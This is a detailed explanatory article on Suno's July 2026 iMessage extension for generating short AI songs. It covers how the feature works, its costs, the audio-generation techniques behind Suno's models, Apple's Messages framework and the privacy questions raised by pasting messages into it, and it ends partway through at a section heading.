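# Suno's AI song generator in iMessage

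## What Suno launched in Messages

Suno is an American company whose service of the same name generates songs with vocals, lyrics and instruments from text or audio. On 15 July 2026 it extended its iPhone app so that people can make songs inside Messages, the iPhone app for Apple's iMessage service. A user types an idea or records a voice memo, picks a genre and sends the finished song to the chat. The addition is an iMessage extension, a small program that comes with an ordinary iPhone app, runs inside Messages and can add content to a conversation.

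Suno gave the launch little publicity. It sent out a press release and added an entry to its release notes, but its blog index lists no post about the feature, though it lists posts from 14 July and 31 July on other subjects. People who like the feature treat a song about last night's dinner as one more way of joking with friends, while critics see no point in a song that took the sender no effort. There is also a wider dispute over where Suno got its music, and record labels and other rightsholders are suing it over the recordings it used to train its models.

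### Suno before July 2026

Suno's four founders, Mikey Shulman, Georg Kucsko, Martin Camacho and Keenan Freyberg, worked together at Kensho, an AI start-up, before they set up Suno in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private technology companies, reports that all four were hobbyist musicians. They first planned to use AI to navigate and analyse music libraries, but switched to generating music, which they had started as an after-hours project. In April 2023 they released Bark, an open-source model that produces speech and other audio from text. They released an early version of the song generator in mid-2023 as a bot on Discord, a chat service, and a website followed in December.

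That same month Suno released a plug-in for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, according to Neowin's *Suno AI music and song generator app now available for iOS devices*. The iPhone app came out on 1 July 2024. It was available only in the United States at first, according to Tom's Guide's *Suno launches iPhone app*. An Android app followed in December 2024. On 4 June 2026, six weeks before the Messages launch, Suno announced in *Share from iOS Notes and Voice Memos* that iPhone users could send lyrics from Apple's Notes app, or a recording from Voice Memos, straight to Suno's creation screen. Sharing this way takes users to Suno's own app, while the Messages extension lets them stay in the chat.

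Suno was already a large company when it launched the extension. *Suno now lets iPhone users generate songs directly in iMessage* (Mendes, 2026) reported more than 2 million paid subscribers and 7 million songs a day. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno brings its voice clone tool to iOS and Android* dates the subscriber count to February and adds that investors valued Suno at $5.4 billion in June. According to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026), the company had also passed $300 million in annual recurring revenue by February, and more than 100 million people had used the service. These figures cover Suno as a whole. Suno has not said how many people make songs in Messages or how often, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the extension is popular.

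### From the plus button to the chat

To open Suno in Messages, users tap the plus button beside the text field and choose it from the list of iMessage apps. They can then type or record a prompt for the song. Engadget's *Suno brings its gen AI music gunk to iMessage* reports that they can also paste in a friend's text, such as a long complaint about a landlord. They choose a genre, generate the song, and can refresh for new versions until they get one they want to send. The song then goes into the conversation, where the friend can play it and reply with a song of their own.

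Suno's own instructions, in its *What's New* release notes, are shorter and have five steps: update the app, tap the plus icon and find Suno, record or type, select styles, and send. They omit refreshing, which was in the press release and which Ravi Teja KNTS, in *Suno now lets you create AI songs inside iMessage*, described from Suno's demonstration video.

The accounts also differ on what the user should type. In its release note, Suno tells people to type in their song lyrics, while KNTS tells them to enter what they want the song to be about, and the press release refers to a text prompt. If the extension treats the text as lyrics, the song will use the friend's landlord complaint word for word, whereas a description would lead Suno to write new lyrics about landlords. Suno's main app accepts both, and the extension may well do so too, but the release note doesn't make this clear.

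The description of the voice option has a similar gap. On the App Store's *Suno* page in May 2026, the company invited users of the main app to sing a melody, hum a tune or tap out a beat. For Messages, it mentioned only recording with one's voice. Users might expect the extension to include a hummed tune in the song or treat spoken words as instructions, but the launch announcements don't promise either.

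The name Suno gave the feature, "iMessage Keyboard Integration", is also a little misleading. The extension sits in the app drawer in Messages, next to the other iMessage apps. It does not replace the letter keys or work in WhatsApp or email, as a third-party iPhone keyboard would. For chats in other apps, Suno already had a more laborious method, which it still offers. In *Turn Your Text Messages Into a Song*, a page built around a TikTok trend, Suno tells users to take a screenshot of a conversation, copy the text from the image, paste it into Suno's website, download the song and post it. This method works with any chat app whose text is legible on the screen, including on Android phones.

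### Requirements and limits

The user needs an iPhone with iOS 18 or later and the latest version of the free Suno app. The extension installs automatically with the app, and KNTS reports that users can move or hide it in the app drawer. According to the press release, the extension would be available worldwide, whereas the iPhone app launched only in the United States two years earlier. The app's App Store age rating is 13 and up. The extension has no Android version because iMessage apps run only in Apple's Messages.

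The recipient also needs the Suno app. Mendes and KNTS both attribute this requirement to Suno, and Engadget specified that a recipient without the app cannot hear the song. Suno's release note omits the requirement and says recipients can listen directly in iMessage, which is true only of those who have installed the app. The app took up 335 megabytes in May, and few people will download that much to hear a half-minute joke song. KNTS thought the feature better suited to group chats in which everyone is willing to install the app. That seems right, although one member who won't install it, or who has an Android phone, is enough to spoil it.

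Engadget reported that the generator produces 30-second songs, and Mangalam (2026), in *You can now generate songs in your iMessage chats*, gave the same figure a day after the launch. Some other accounts described full songs, while Mendes and KNTS gave no length. On 17 July, the Italian site Punto Informatico repeated the 30-second figure in *Suno arriva su iMessage* and cited Suno's release note, but the note gave no length as of late November. The Italian article follows Engadget's so closely, including the advice to sing a silly song into a voice note instead, that it hardly counts as an independent source.

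Thirty seconds is the better-supported length for a song made in Messages. Two outlets published that figure within about a day of the launch, and no report that gives a length in seconds contradicts them. The claim that the feature makes full songs probably comes from Suno's website, where pasting in a conversation does produce one. Suno's ordinary songs are several times longer than 30 seconds. It was already advertising two-minute songs in March 2024, and a picture of the phone app in its recent release notes shows a track of 3 minutes 49 seconds. Suno did not explain whether the sender can open the clip in the main app and extend it to full length.

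### Did Apple have a part in it?

Interspace Music, in *Suno Unveils Function for Making Songs in iMessage*, reported that Suno and Apple had "partnered" on the feature and described it as a major collaboration between two massive companies that might have drastic effects on music. If that were true, it would be the most important fact about the launch, because Apple licenses recordings for Apple Music from the labels that are suing Suno, and helping Suno would amount to taking a side.

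There is no good evidence of a partnership between Suno and Apple. Interspace Music based its article on Suno's press release, and the company's list of functions, which the article reprints, doesn't mention a deal with Apple. Suno claims no partnership in its release note. The partnerships category on its blog doesn't mention Apple either, though it includes much smaller partnerships, such as a project with a charity that makes songs for children and elderly people facing illness. No statement from Apple has turned up. Mendes, who covers Apple for a living, wrote only that Suno had brought song generation to iMessage.

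Suno also did not need Apple as a partner. According to Apple's developer help page *Add iMessage app information*, developers can use the Messages framework, a set of ready-made software parts, to build a sticker pack or an iMessage app. They can offer it alone or, as Suno did, as an extension of an iPhone app. The developer fills in a record for the store and supplies an icon for Messages along with the usual one. Customers can then find the program in a store inside Messages, which Apple's *Use iMessage apps on your iPhone and iPad* says they can reach through the same plus button. Apple controls that store and can refuse an app, so it has at least tolerated Suno's extension, as it has every sticker pack on sale there. Most likely, somebody at Interspace Music took "in iMessage" to mean "with Apple".

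### What it costs

The extension has no separate price. Suno sells its service through credits, and a song normally uses five. In mid-2026, the company offered three plans.

| Plan | Price | Credits | Songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 50 a day | 10 a day |
| Pro | $10 a month, or $96 a year | 2,500 a month | up to 500 a month |
| Premier | $30 a month, or $289 a year | 10,000 a month | up to 2,000 a month |

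The credits come from Suno's *What type of plan do I have?* and the prices from the App Store. The free plan is generous for texting friends. Used fully every day, it provides about 300 songs a month, well over half of what Pro allows. Much of what Pro adds is of little use in a chat, including the commercial use rights, longer uploads and tools for splitting a song into its parts that Suno lists in *Start making music for free*. Pro subscribers got a better model, v5.5, while free users had v4.5-all. Unlike free users, they can also buy more credits when they run out.

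Suno did not say whether songs made in Messages use credits, which is the main detail it left out. In release notes for other features, it told users that Hooks, which pair songs with short videos, use no credits, but that songs made through its connector for chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT do. The safer guess is that songs made in Messages also use credits, since each one takes computing time to generate, whereas Hooks are free because the user supplies the video and Suno generates nothing. Suno may, however, charge less for 30 seconds than for a full song, or waive the charge to attract the friends who must install the app.

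If each new version made with the refresh button uses the usual five credits, a free user gets ten attempts a day, including rejected ones, and could use them all on one song. Suno also did not say whether it keeps texted songs in the sender's library, as it does with songs made through the chatbot connector, or whether recipients need an account as well as the app to listen.

### Changes since the launch

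By late November 2026, Suno had published more than a dozen further release notes, covering features such as albums that users can publish on Suno and a model that performs speeches over music. None described a change to the extension, so based on those notes, the steps appear to have been the same as in July. Music Business Worldwide included the extension in an August list of recent updates but reported nothing new about it.

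The models behind it did change. In September Suno released a new family, v6, and Axios reported that it would retire all the earlier ones. Free users now get the faster, lighter v6-mini, while only subscribers get v6 and the less predictable v6-wild. Suno has not said which model handles requests from Messages. In November the free plan still included 50 credits a day but no song downloads, according to *Suno Free Plan 2026* (2026) by the price tracker CostBench.

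Other companies have put song generators into their own chat apps. In October, *Instagram adds AI songs to DMs* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Instagram users could add lyrics, choose a genre and send the resulting song as a direct message. Snapchat had recently introduced a similar option for paying users, Snap-to-Song, which turns the text of messages into lyrics. Because these generators are built into the chat apps, a sender does not have to persuade a friend to install a second app.

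## How Suno turns a prompt into a song

Suno has published no technical description of how its system turns a prompt typed in Messages, such as "a country song about being late for dinner", into a song. The fullest account comes from its chief executive, Mikey Shulman, who explained how the models handle a similar request in *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview recorded before the release of v6. He was describing Suno's service as a whole. The Messages extension probably sends its prompts through the same stages, but Suno has not confirmed this.

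### Lyrics and style

According to Shulman, Suno first uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to write the lyrics, which in this case would be about "being late for dinner." Suno also expands the word "country" into more detailed cues about genre and style. Shulman gave no examples of these cues, but for this song they might include an acoustic guitar, a relaxed tempo and a singer with a drawl. The audio model then generates the sound from the lyrics and cues together.

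A prompt this short leaves out who was late, why, and whether the cook forgave them, so the language model has to make up these details. Shulman accepts that the first attempt will probably miss what the user had in mind and expects people to try again, which in Messages means pressing the refresh button. Pasting in a real conversation gives the language model more detail to work with. For TechRadar's *I turned my text messages into a song with Suno*, a reporter pasted in an ordinary chat about dinner plans, with no further instructions, and got back a pop duet. Two voices traded lines as the friends had, and the decision to have sushi became the chorus. Suno also added lines that neither friend had written, though the reporter thought they could have.

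Suno writes lyrics in a separate stage, which users of the phone app can adjust. *Mobile App Improvements*, a Suno release note from May 2026, announced a menu for choosing between the company's lyrics models. Suno's instructions for Messages don't mention this menu.

Shulman said Suno is very good at country and pop, and he suspects that more formulaic genres are easier for it. He thinks Suno's worst results in those genres have improved as much as its best. In other genres, he thinks only the best results have improved, so Suno still makes a lot of bad music, along with some excellent songs for people willing to keep generating. Someone texting a joke will rarely try more than a few times, so the quality of an average attempt matters more in a chat than that of the best one.

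### Voice and instruments as one sound

Suno's audio model produces the singer and the instruments together. Shulman said the model receives no information about which sounds are vocals and which are instruments, and no list of notes or instruments to choose from. He argued that such a list would limit the model, because a model built around the 12 tones of Western music could only produce those 12, and one built around 200 instruments could never produce the sound of another. As evidence, he cited unusual music that users have made with Suno, such as trap (a style of hip-hop) with a sitar, and microtonal music, which uses pitches between the usual 12.

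*SongEcho* (2026), a paper on generating cover versions, lists several research systems that handle vocals and accompaniment separately. Melodist generates the vocals first and then the accompaniment, while YuE and SongGen represent the two separately within one system. This makes it easier to extract the voice later, whereas Suno has to split a finished mix. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *杀入Billboard* that in June Suno stopped separating the parts with a conventional algorithm and began generating each part anew. The new method keeps the drums from leaking into the vocal track, but the new parts do not always match the original song. These differences matter little to someone who only wants to send a friend the whole clip.

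### Why raw sound is hard to model

A digital recording is a list of numbers, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. Shulman said Suno works with sound sampled 48,000 times a second. Thirty seconds of the dinner song would take 30 × 48,000 = 1.44 million numbers per channel, or 2.88 million in stereo. The lyrics for those 30 seconds might contain 60 words.

Each number also carries very little meaning. At 120 beats a minute, one beat lasts half a second and covers 24,000 numbers. If a chorus comes back after 30 seconds, a model has to match something it produced 1.44 million numbers earlier, while getting each consonant and drum hit right within a few hundred numbers. Text is much easier to handle because it already comes in words and letters, each drawn from a limited set.

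*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) traces the field back to systems that generated sound directly, predicting the wave one number at a time. By 2020, a system called Jukebox, which worked on compressed sound, could produce whole songs with singing, but the sound quality was low and generation took hours.

Shulman said Suno's founders first estimated that generating good music would take roughly a hundred times the computing power and model size they could expect to have. The arithmetic was right, he said, but they then found a way to compress audio so efficiently that they no longer needed that much. Even so, their models before the Discord launch made clips of only 12.5 seconds and did not always sing the requested words.

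### Compressing sound into audio tokens

A program called a codec does the compressing. Its encoder turns the sound wave into a much shorter series of codes, and its decoder turns the codes back into sound. When the codes come from a fixed list, researchers call them audio tokens. A music generator can learn to predict these tokens, much as a language model predicts words, and the decoder then turns them into sound. Shulman's remark that Suno models "everything as sound" is consistent with this, because audio tokens describe sound rather than notes on a score.

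Suno does not publish the design of its current codec, so the following count uses EnCodec, a published codec from Meta, as an illustration. Suno used EnCodec in Bark, its open model of 2023. Bark's model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, describes a chain of three models. The first turns text into tokens that outline the audio, the second turns the outline into two streams of EnCodec tokens, and the third expands those two streams to eight. According to the Bark guide for OpenVINO, Intel's software toolkit, using EnCodec let outsiders run Bark with public code. Suno may well have had a different codec for its own use.

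Modrzejewski and colleagues work through the numbers for MusicGen, an open music model from Meta that uses its own version of EnCodec. This version takes single-channel sound at 32,000 samples a second and splits it into frames of 640 samples, or 50 frames a second. It describes each frame with four tokens, so one second of music takes 200 tokens and 30 seconds take 6,000. As raw sound, the same 30 seconds would be 960,000 numbers, 160 times as many.

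The four tokens work as successive corrections. The encoder first sums up a frame as a set of numbers, *e*. The codec then picks the closest match, *c*₁, from a table of 2,048 standard patterns. It subtracts *c*₁ from *e* and looks in another table for the pattern closest to the remainder, *r*₁ = *e* − *c*₁. After four rounds, it has approximated the frame as *c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ + *c*₄. A single table offering as many combinations would need 2,048⁴ entries, or about 17.6 trillion. The early tokens carry most of the sound, so without the later ones the music is coarser but still recognisable.

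MusicGen also saves time by predicting the four streams of tokens almost in parallel. Each stream starts one step after the last, which Modrzejewski and colleagues compare to the voices in a canon. A 30-second clip takes 1,503 steps, including three at the end for the delayed streams, instead of the 6,000 needed to predict every token separately. Each additional second of music adds 50 steps.

| Length of song | Raw samples (32,000 a second) | Audio tokens | Prediction steps |
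|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 960,000 | 6,000 | 1,503 |
| 3½ minutes | 6.72 million | 42,000 | 10,503 |
| 8 minutes | 15.36 million | 96,000 | 24,003 |

The decoder can only rebuild what the tokens preserve. Using fewer tokens per second reduces the computation needed to generate a song and makes longer songs possible, but it usually loses some detail in the sound.

### Autoregression and diffusion

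Suno's audio models have been autoregressive, which means that they produce a song in order, predicting each piece from the prompt and everything before it. In symbols, the model treats the probability of a whole song as a product:

P(song | prompt) = P(*t*₁ | prompt) × P(*t*₂ | *t*₁, prompt) × P(*t*₃ | *t*₁, *t*₂, prompt) × …

Here each *t* is a token, or a small group of tokens predicted in one step. During training, the developers run the model on real recordings and adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that came next. To make a song, the system draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same request for a country song can produce a different tune each time.

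Diffusion models work on a whole passage at once. During training, the developers take a compressed recording and mix it with random noise, so that the model receives

noisy version = *a* × recording + *b* × noise

with *b* small for light noise and large for heavy noise. The model learns to estimate the noise in the mixture. To generate, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time until a piece of music that fits the prompt remains. The number of rounds does not depend on the length of the song, although each round takes more computing for a longer one. An autoregressive model, by contrast, needs more steps for every extra second.

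Shulman told Sequoia Capital that Suno chose autoregression because it wanted to make full songs. When Suno started, most of the available technology produced 10 or 12 seconds of music. He thought a song was a story that needed about three and a half minutes, and he was willing to give up sound quality for that length. For a long time, he said, every competitor sounded crisper, and Suno's songs sounded so bad that anyone could recognise one within a second.

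The choice also made generation slower. *SongEcho* lists long generation times as a notable limitation of autoregressive song models, and builds on a diffusion model partly for that reason.

The trade-off between song length and crisp sound is weaker in newer models. Modrzejewski and colleagues know of only one comparison of autoregressive and diffusion methods that kept the training data and model architecture the same, and in it neither was better overall. Many recent systems combine the two, using an autoregressive model to plan the song and a diffusion model to fill in the sound.

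*ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model of this combined kind. Given the dinner prompt, its language model would write a plan that sets the tempo, key, length and structure, along with the lyrics and a description of the style. It would also produce a rough sketch of the music at five codes a second, or 150 codes for a 30-second clip. A diffusion model then turns the plan and the sketch into stereo audio at 48,000 samples a second. The diffusion model works with a compressed version of the audio that has 25 frames a second. The developers call this a 1,920-fold compression, but that figure counts only frames. Each frame holds 64 numbers, so a 30-second stereo clip shrinks from 2.88 million numbers to 48,000, a 60-fold reduction.

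The developers also trained a faster version of the diffusion model that removes noise in eight rounds instead of 50. They report that it makes a four-minute track in about one second on an A100, a data-centre chip. On an RTX 3090, a graphics card for home computers, they report a full song in under ten seconds, so diffusion is no longer limited to short clips.

ACE-Step 1.5 also comes close to Suno in quality. Listeners in blind comparisons placed it between Suno v4.5 and v5, although StepFun, the company that organised the comparisons, had helped to lead the project. On automatic measures, it scored slightly higher than v5 for musicality (4.67 to 4.62) but much lower for matching the requested lyrics (26.3 to 34.2). Suno's lead on lyrics is probably real, because the developers calculated that score with their own model, which would be more likely to favour their system. The lyrics score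 also matters most for a joke about dinner, since a friend has to make out the words.

*CMI-RewardBench* (2026), a study of how well automatic judges predict musical preferences, reports a larger gap between open and commercial systems. It ranks systems by comparing pairs of their outputs. Suno v5 places between first and third on every measure, and commercial systems take most of the top five places. The rankings also indicate that other commercial models are catching up with Suno in songs.

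Diffusion is also better suited to changing part of a song. The system can, for example, keep everything except the second verse, replace that verse with noise, and then remove the noise so that the new verse fits the music on either side. 凤凰网 reports that Treblo, a small rival of Suno formerly called Sonauto, attracted its first users with this feature, which Suno's method did not support at the time. Suno has since added tools for replacing a section but has not explained how they work.

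### Training on people's preferences

Predicting what comes next in real recordings teaches a model to make plausible music, but not necessarily music that people like. Developers therefore often add a stage of training on preference data, which are records of the outputs people chose or rated highly. In one common method, described by Modrzejewski and colleagues, they give each generated song a score for how much people would like it and then adjust the model to maximise

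average score − β × distance from the original model

The distance measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original model's. Without that term, the new model could drift towards a narrow set of songs that happen to score well. A larger β keeps it closer to the original. Another method uses pairs of songs made from the same prompt instead of scores. It raises the probability of the song people preferred and lowers that of the other, relative to the original model.

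Suno has an unusually large supply of such data because its users generate millions of songs a day. Shulman said the company uses it to train its models by reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes the formula above, and to find out which research ideas work. He doubts that Suno could have developed its current techniques without it. The extension could supply more, since a user who refreshes twice and sends the third version has in effect picked one song out of three. Suno has not said whether it records those choices, which would be hard to interpret because people texting friends may send the funniest version rather than the best.

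Developers can also improve a model without asking listeners. Gong and colleagues built a training method that rewards ACE-Step 1.5 when its internal signals indicate that the lyrics and audio line up. They report a correlation of more than 95 percent between that measure and human judgements of whether the words were in time. Their published automatic scores are for a version without this training, so they don't show whether the training would have closed the gap with Suno on lyrics.

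Preference data are also central to Shulman's claim that music is "really not a scale problem". He argued that developers of language models have made steady gains by building larger ones, partly because they can check the answers against tests. Music has no right answers and, in his view, no benchmarks, so developers have no obvious target for a larger model. He also said that measured preferences predict success poorly. If listeners preferred one new model to its predecessor by 10 percent and another by 15 percent, developers still could not tell much about which would be more popular with users.

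Shulman overstates this a little. Music benchmarks do exist, including those used to compare Suno with ACE-Step 1.5, but Modrzejewski and colleagues found that the most widely used automatic measure agrees only weakly with human preferences. The size of ACE-Step 1.5 also partly supports him. Its diffusion model has about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the language model used in its tests has 1.7 billion, far fewer than leading chatbots have. However, Gong and colleagues say this small size limits what ACE-Step 1.5 can do, and they plan to make it larger. Scale probably matters less in music than in language, but there is no good evidence that it has stopped mattering.

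### Small models and short clips

Shulman said another reason for keeping the models small is that people get their music sooner. Speed matters more in Messages than on Suno's website, because a conversation can move on while the sender waits. By the EnCodec count above, a 30-second clip takes about a seventh as many steps as a song lasting three and a half minutes. It should take somewhat less than a seventh of the time, because an autoregressive model has to process a longer sequence at each new step. To make 30 seconds of music in ten seconds, such a model would have to complete about 150 steps a second.

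Suno has not published how long the extension takes to generate a song. In its press release, Suno promised that users could send songs "instantly", but a song has to be generated before it can be sent.

Suno's original reason for choosing autoregression, to tell a story over several minutes, matters little for a thirty-second clip, which has room for a verse and perhaps a chorus. The extension benefits more from Suno's work on clear singing, lyrics that fit the prompt and short waits.

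### From v5.5 to v6

Suno released v5.5 in March 2026, four months before the Messages extension. Suno promised richer arrangements and sharper vocals in *Introducing v5.5* (2026), but most of the changes concerned personalisation. The Voices feature let subscribers make songs in their own singing voice. To check that the voice was theirs, Suno asked them to speak a random phrase and compared it with the singing (Shulman, *Suno v5.5*, 2026). Subscribers could also create up to three custom versions of the model, each from at least six of their own tracks. My Taste, which was open to everyone, learned which genres and moods a user often chose.

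At first, people had to set up Voices on a desktop computer. Music Business Worldwide reported that on 7 August Suno brought it to phones and opened a limited version to free users. Suno has not announced Voices for the Messages extension.

The v6 family followed on 9 September. Suno's product chief, Jack Brody, told Axios that the company had built it from the ground up on licensed music and user data, while keeping what it had learned from earlier models about technique and people's preferences. Suno did not say whether v6 changed the balance between autoregression and diffusion. Brody described the new models as faster and better at following detailed instructions. Suno published no measurements with the launch, and the comparisons with ACE-Step 1.5 and in *CMI-RewardBench* include no Suno model later than v5.

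The three models differ mainly in how closely they follow the prompt. Suno's help page *What's new in v6?* describes v6 as the balanced model for everyday use and v6-wild as one that strays further from the prompt. It recommends v6-mini for quick ideas and for making many songs. All three can produce up to eight minutes of music in one go. In *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026), Suno claims that v6-mini gives better and faster results than any other free music model, but again provides no test results.

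The larger change in v6 was in editing. Users can ask in ordinary language for a gospel choir in the chorus, or replace one word of the lyrics without changing the rest of the song. They can also combine the vocals of one song with the drums of another, and start from an image or a video as well as from text and audio. The one-word edit would be particularly useful in Messages, because a sender could correct a friend's name and keep a good tune. But Suno announced it for the service in general, and the only way Suno has described to change a song in the extension is to refresh and get a new one.

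Suno has not said which of the three models the extension uses. On its website, users choose a model from a menu beside the prompt, but its instructions for Messages include no such step. Because Suno is retiring its older models, the extension must already run on some version of v6 or be due to move to one. Free users most likely get v6-mini, the only v6 model their plan includes. The model for subscribers is harder to guess, because Suno could give them the v6 they pay for or use v6-mini for everyone to keep the wait short.

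## How the song travels in a chat, and who sees the words

Once Suno has generated a clip, its extension must use Apple's developer tools to add it to the conversation. Apple's documentation of those tools is enough to work out whether a friend really needs the Suno app to listen, and how much of a conversation Suno can read.

### How an extension runs

When a user opens Suno in iMessage, the iPhone starts the extension as a separate program, and Messages gives it an object that represents the open conversation. Apple's *iMessage Apps and Stickers, Part 2* (2016), a developer talk from the year the system came out, explains this process. The extension draws its own screen inside Messages. It starts in a small panel, where it cannot use the keyboard, and has to fill the screen before the user can type a prompt. The iPhone shuts extensions down soon after the user leaves them, so someone who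 goes back to the chat while waiting for a song may have to reopen Suno to collect it.

An extension can put text, stickers, media files or interactive messages into the chat, and Apple's developer reference page *MSConversation* lists a command for each. In 2016, Apple's engineers told developers that an extension could only place content in the text field, so the user always decided whether to send it. Apple has since added commands that send content directly. In Suno's instructions, the last step is still for the user to send the song.

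An interactive message is a bubble that belongs to the app that made it. It has a layout that sets its appearance and a web address that can carry data for the app, according to Apple's *MSMessage*. In the engineers' demonstration, two people built an ice cream by passing a bubble back and forth. One chose the cone, then the other tapped the bubble and the extension opened at the choice of flavours. A song app could let a friend tap a song and reply with another in the same way. The bubble can also hold a recording, which Messages displays as a waveform, according to Apple's *mediaFileURL*.

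| What the extension inserts | What it can carry | What a friend without the app gets |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Words or a web address | The words, or a link to open |
| Media file | A recording, picture or video | A file to open |
| Interactive message, standard layout | A picture or media file, captions and a web address | The bubble, with the name of the app behind it |
| Interactive message, live layout | A working screen from the extension | A standard layout that the developer has to supply as a substitute |

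The rule about the substitute comes from Apple's *MSMessageLiveLayout*. Microsoft's programming guide *Advanced Message App Extensions in Xamarin.iOS* adds that tapping the app's name under the bubble opens the app's page in the store. On a Mac, clicking the bubble opens its web address in a browser. A friend without Suno should therefore see something in the chat, but may not be able to play the song.

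Playing sound from a bubble is also awkward for developers. In *Send Custom Interactive Layout in iMessage Extension*, a question on Apple's developer site, a programmer had put audio in an interactive message and wanted a tap only to play it. Instead, the tap expanded the extension to fill the screen. If Suno's bubbles work similarly, the friend needs the extension because it plays the song.

### Does the friend have to have Suno?

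Apple's system does not require both people to have the app. Suno could have saved the clip on the sender's phone and inserted it as an ordinary file. Apple's *insertAttachment(_:withAlternateFilename:completionHandler:)* describes a command that places a media file in the text field for the user to send. The page doesn't mention audio, but the only limit it sets on file types is for Messages' camera and FaceTime, where extensions can insert only images. The recipient could then have played the song without Suno, probably even on an Android phone. At 128,000 bits a second, a common rate for MP3 files, a 30-second clip takes up about 480 kilobytes, while the Suno app is about 700 times larger.

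Suno could also have inserted a link to the song on its website. Developers have been able to use both methods since 2016, so the two-app rule results from how Suno built the extension.

It is unclear whether a friend needs the Suno app to hear a song or only to reply with one. The wording in KNTS, that both people need the app "to use the feature", could mean only that the friend needs it to reply. Engadget reported that the friend needs it even to hear the first song. If so, Suno almost certainly sends an interactive message, since an audio file would play without the app. Suno has not said which type it uses.

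Suno has not explained why it chose this design, so its motive can only be inferred. The simplest explanation is that Suno wants more users, and a song from a friend is a good reason to install an app. An interactive message also makes it easier to reply with another song. Suno may also have wanted to control copies. Music Business Worldwide reported that when Suno settled with Warner Music Group in November 2025, it said people would be able to play and share songs made on the free plan but not download them. A song sent as an audio file is in effect a download. But Suno was still offering free users MP3 files on its page for the text-to-song trend, which began in April 2026, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

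By mid-June 2026, a month before Suno's launch, a small developer called RET Development was offering *TextTunes*, an iMessage extension for AI songs that works in much the same way as Suno's. According to its App Store page, TextTunes generates a song in under a minute and the friend gets the track "right in the chat". The page doesn't specify whether the friend needs to install TextTunes. It advertises sharing the same songs through Instagram, TikTok and AirDrop (Apple's system for passing files between nearby devices), so TextTunes can evidently export them.

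TextTunes is also much smaller than Suno's app, at 41 megabytes, and runs on iPhones with software as old as iOS 15.1, so a friend who did have to install it could do so more easily. Few people seem to have tried it, since it had six ratings on the App Store and Suno had 158,000, so a friend is far more likely to have Suno's app already. If TextTunes does send playable files, it is better suited than Suno to texting someone who has never heard of the app.

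### What an extension can read

Suno's extension cannot read the ordinary texts in a user's chats because Apple gives extensions no command for doing so. An extension can read the interactive message that the user has tapped, and Messages also notifies it when one of its own messages arrives while it is running. The engineers told developers that even in a group chat, only the tapped message is available. The landlord complaint from the earlier example therefore reaches Suno only if the user types or pastes it in.

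Apple also withholds names and phone numbers from the extension, which receives a long code for each person in the chat. Apple's *senderParticipantIdentifier* specifies that every device has a different code for the same sender. The codes change if the user deletes and reinstalls the app. An extension can still put a friend's name on a bubble without the developer learning it, because the extension can insert the code and Messages will replace the code with the name from the user's contacts.

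The codes only partly hide who people are. An extension can count the people in a conversation and tell which messages come from the same person. The engineers also said that developers could combine the codes with a web service to help identify people. Suno could do this fairly easily if both people have its app and are logged in. When one account creates a song and another plays it, Suno could infer that the two people text each other. Suno's *Privacy Notice* (2024) says that the company logs playback and social interactions such as likes. Suno has not said that it uses the extension to work out who knows whom, but requiring both people to have the app would make this possible, while sending an audio file would not.

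### Where a pasted message goes

iMessage encrypts the friend's text about the landlord end to end, so only the devices of the people in the chat can decrypt it, and Apple cannot read it on the way. The user then copies the text and pastes it into the extension, which sends it to Suno. iMessage's encryption doesn't cover this transfer, and Suno has to be able to read the words to turn them into a song.

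Suno's song then goes back through the chat, and iMessage encrypts whatever the extension inserts. *Messaging System Interacting With Dynamic Extension App*, a patent on this kind of system reproduced by USPTO.report, describes how the messaging app on the recipient's phone decrypts the content before passing it to the extension. Apple's engineers advised developers of apps for group chats to keep the data on their own servers and send only a token, a short code that identifies it. If Suno does this, the encrypted message contains only a reference to a song that Suno stores.

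Other people may also be able to see the prompt. Suno's *Community Guidelines* (2025) warns that anyone with access to a song can use a feature called Reuse Prompt, and advises users to consider this before sharing links to songs whose prompts or lyrics they want to protect. It also warns that a song set to "Link-Only" is not private, because a user cannot take a link back. Suno has not said which setting applies to songs made in Messages. If it is Link-Only, people in a group chat who receive a two-line chorus might also be able to read the long, private complaint that the sender used as the prompt.

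### Storage, training and tracking

Suno's privacy notice of 23 June 2026 was in force at the launch. ConductAtlas, a service that records changes to companies' terms, found it still in place on 21 October. The clauses reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Suno Privacy Policy* allow Suno to collect the data in anything users record or upload, including voice recordings. Suno transfers the data of people in Europe and Britain to the United States. In its 2024 notice, Suno acknowledged that this material may contain personal information. It set no fixed period for keeping it, and said only that it would do so for as long as was "reasonably necessary" for its purposes.

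Suno also trains on what users give it. Its *CA AB 2013 Disclosure*, a training-data statement named after a California law, lists user content and records of user activity among the sources. The company has more than 100 million audio files with accompanying text, and it makes no exception for words users took from someone else's messages. A pasted complaint could therefore become training data, either as a prompt or as the lyrics of the finished song.

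A future song probably won't repeat one friend's complaint, given how much other material the models learn from. A leak of the stored text is a more realistic danger, and Suno has lost user data before. Music Business Worldwide's *Five things to know about Suno's data breach* reports that the breach happened in November 2025 and that the news site 404 Media revealed it on 15 July 2026, the day the Messages extension came out. The stolen data included more than 55 million email addresses, some phone numbers and tens of thousands of purchase records, according to *Suno Data Breach* by Have I Been Pwned, a site that tells people when their details have leaked. The site's description of the breach doesn't mention prompts or lyrics.

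In May 2026 Suno declared on its App Store label that it may use "User Content" and identifiers to track people across other companies' apps and websites. The label is too coarse to establish whether advertisers might get to read the landlord complaint, because Apple's category of user content covers many things, including photos, recordings and messages to customer support. Developers also fill in the labels themselves. Suno said in its 2024 notice that it does not sell users' information, which is compatible with tracking, since a company can share data for advertising without selling it. On the labels alone, TextTunes is more private than Suno, because RET Development declared no tracking for it and said that it does not link user content to people's identities.

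### The person who wrote the words

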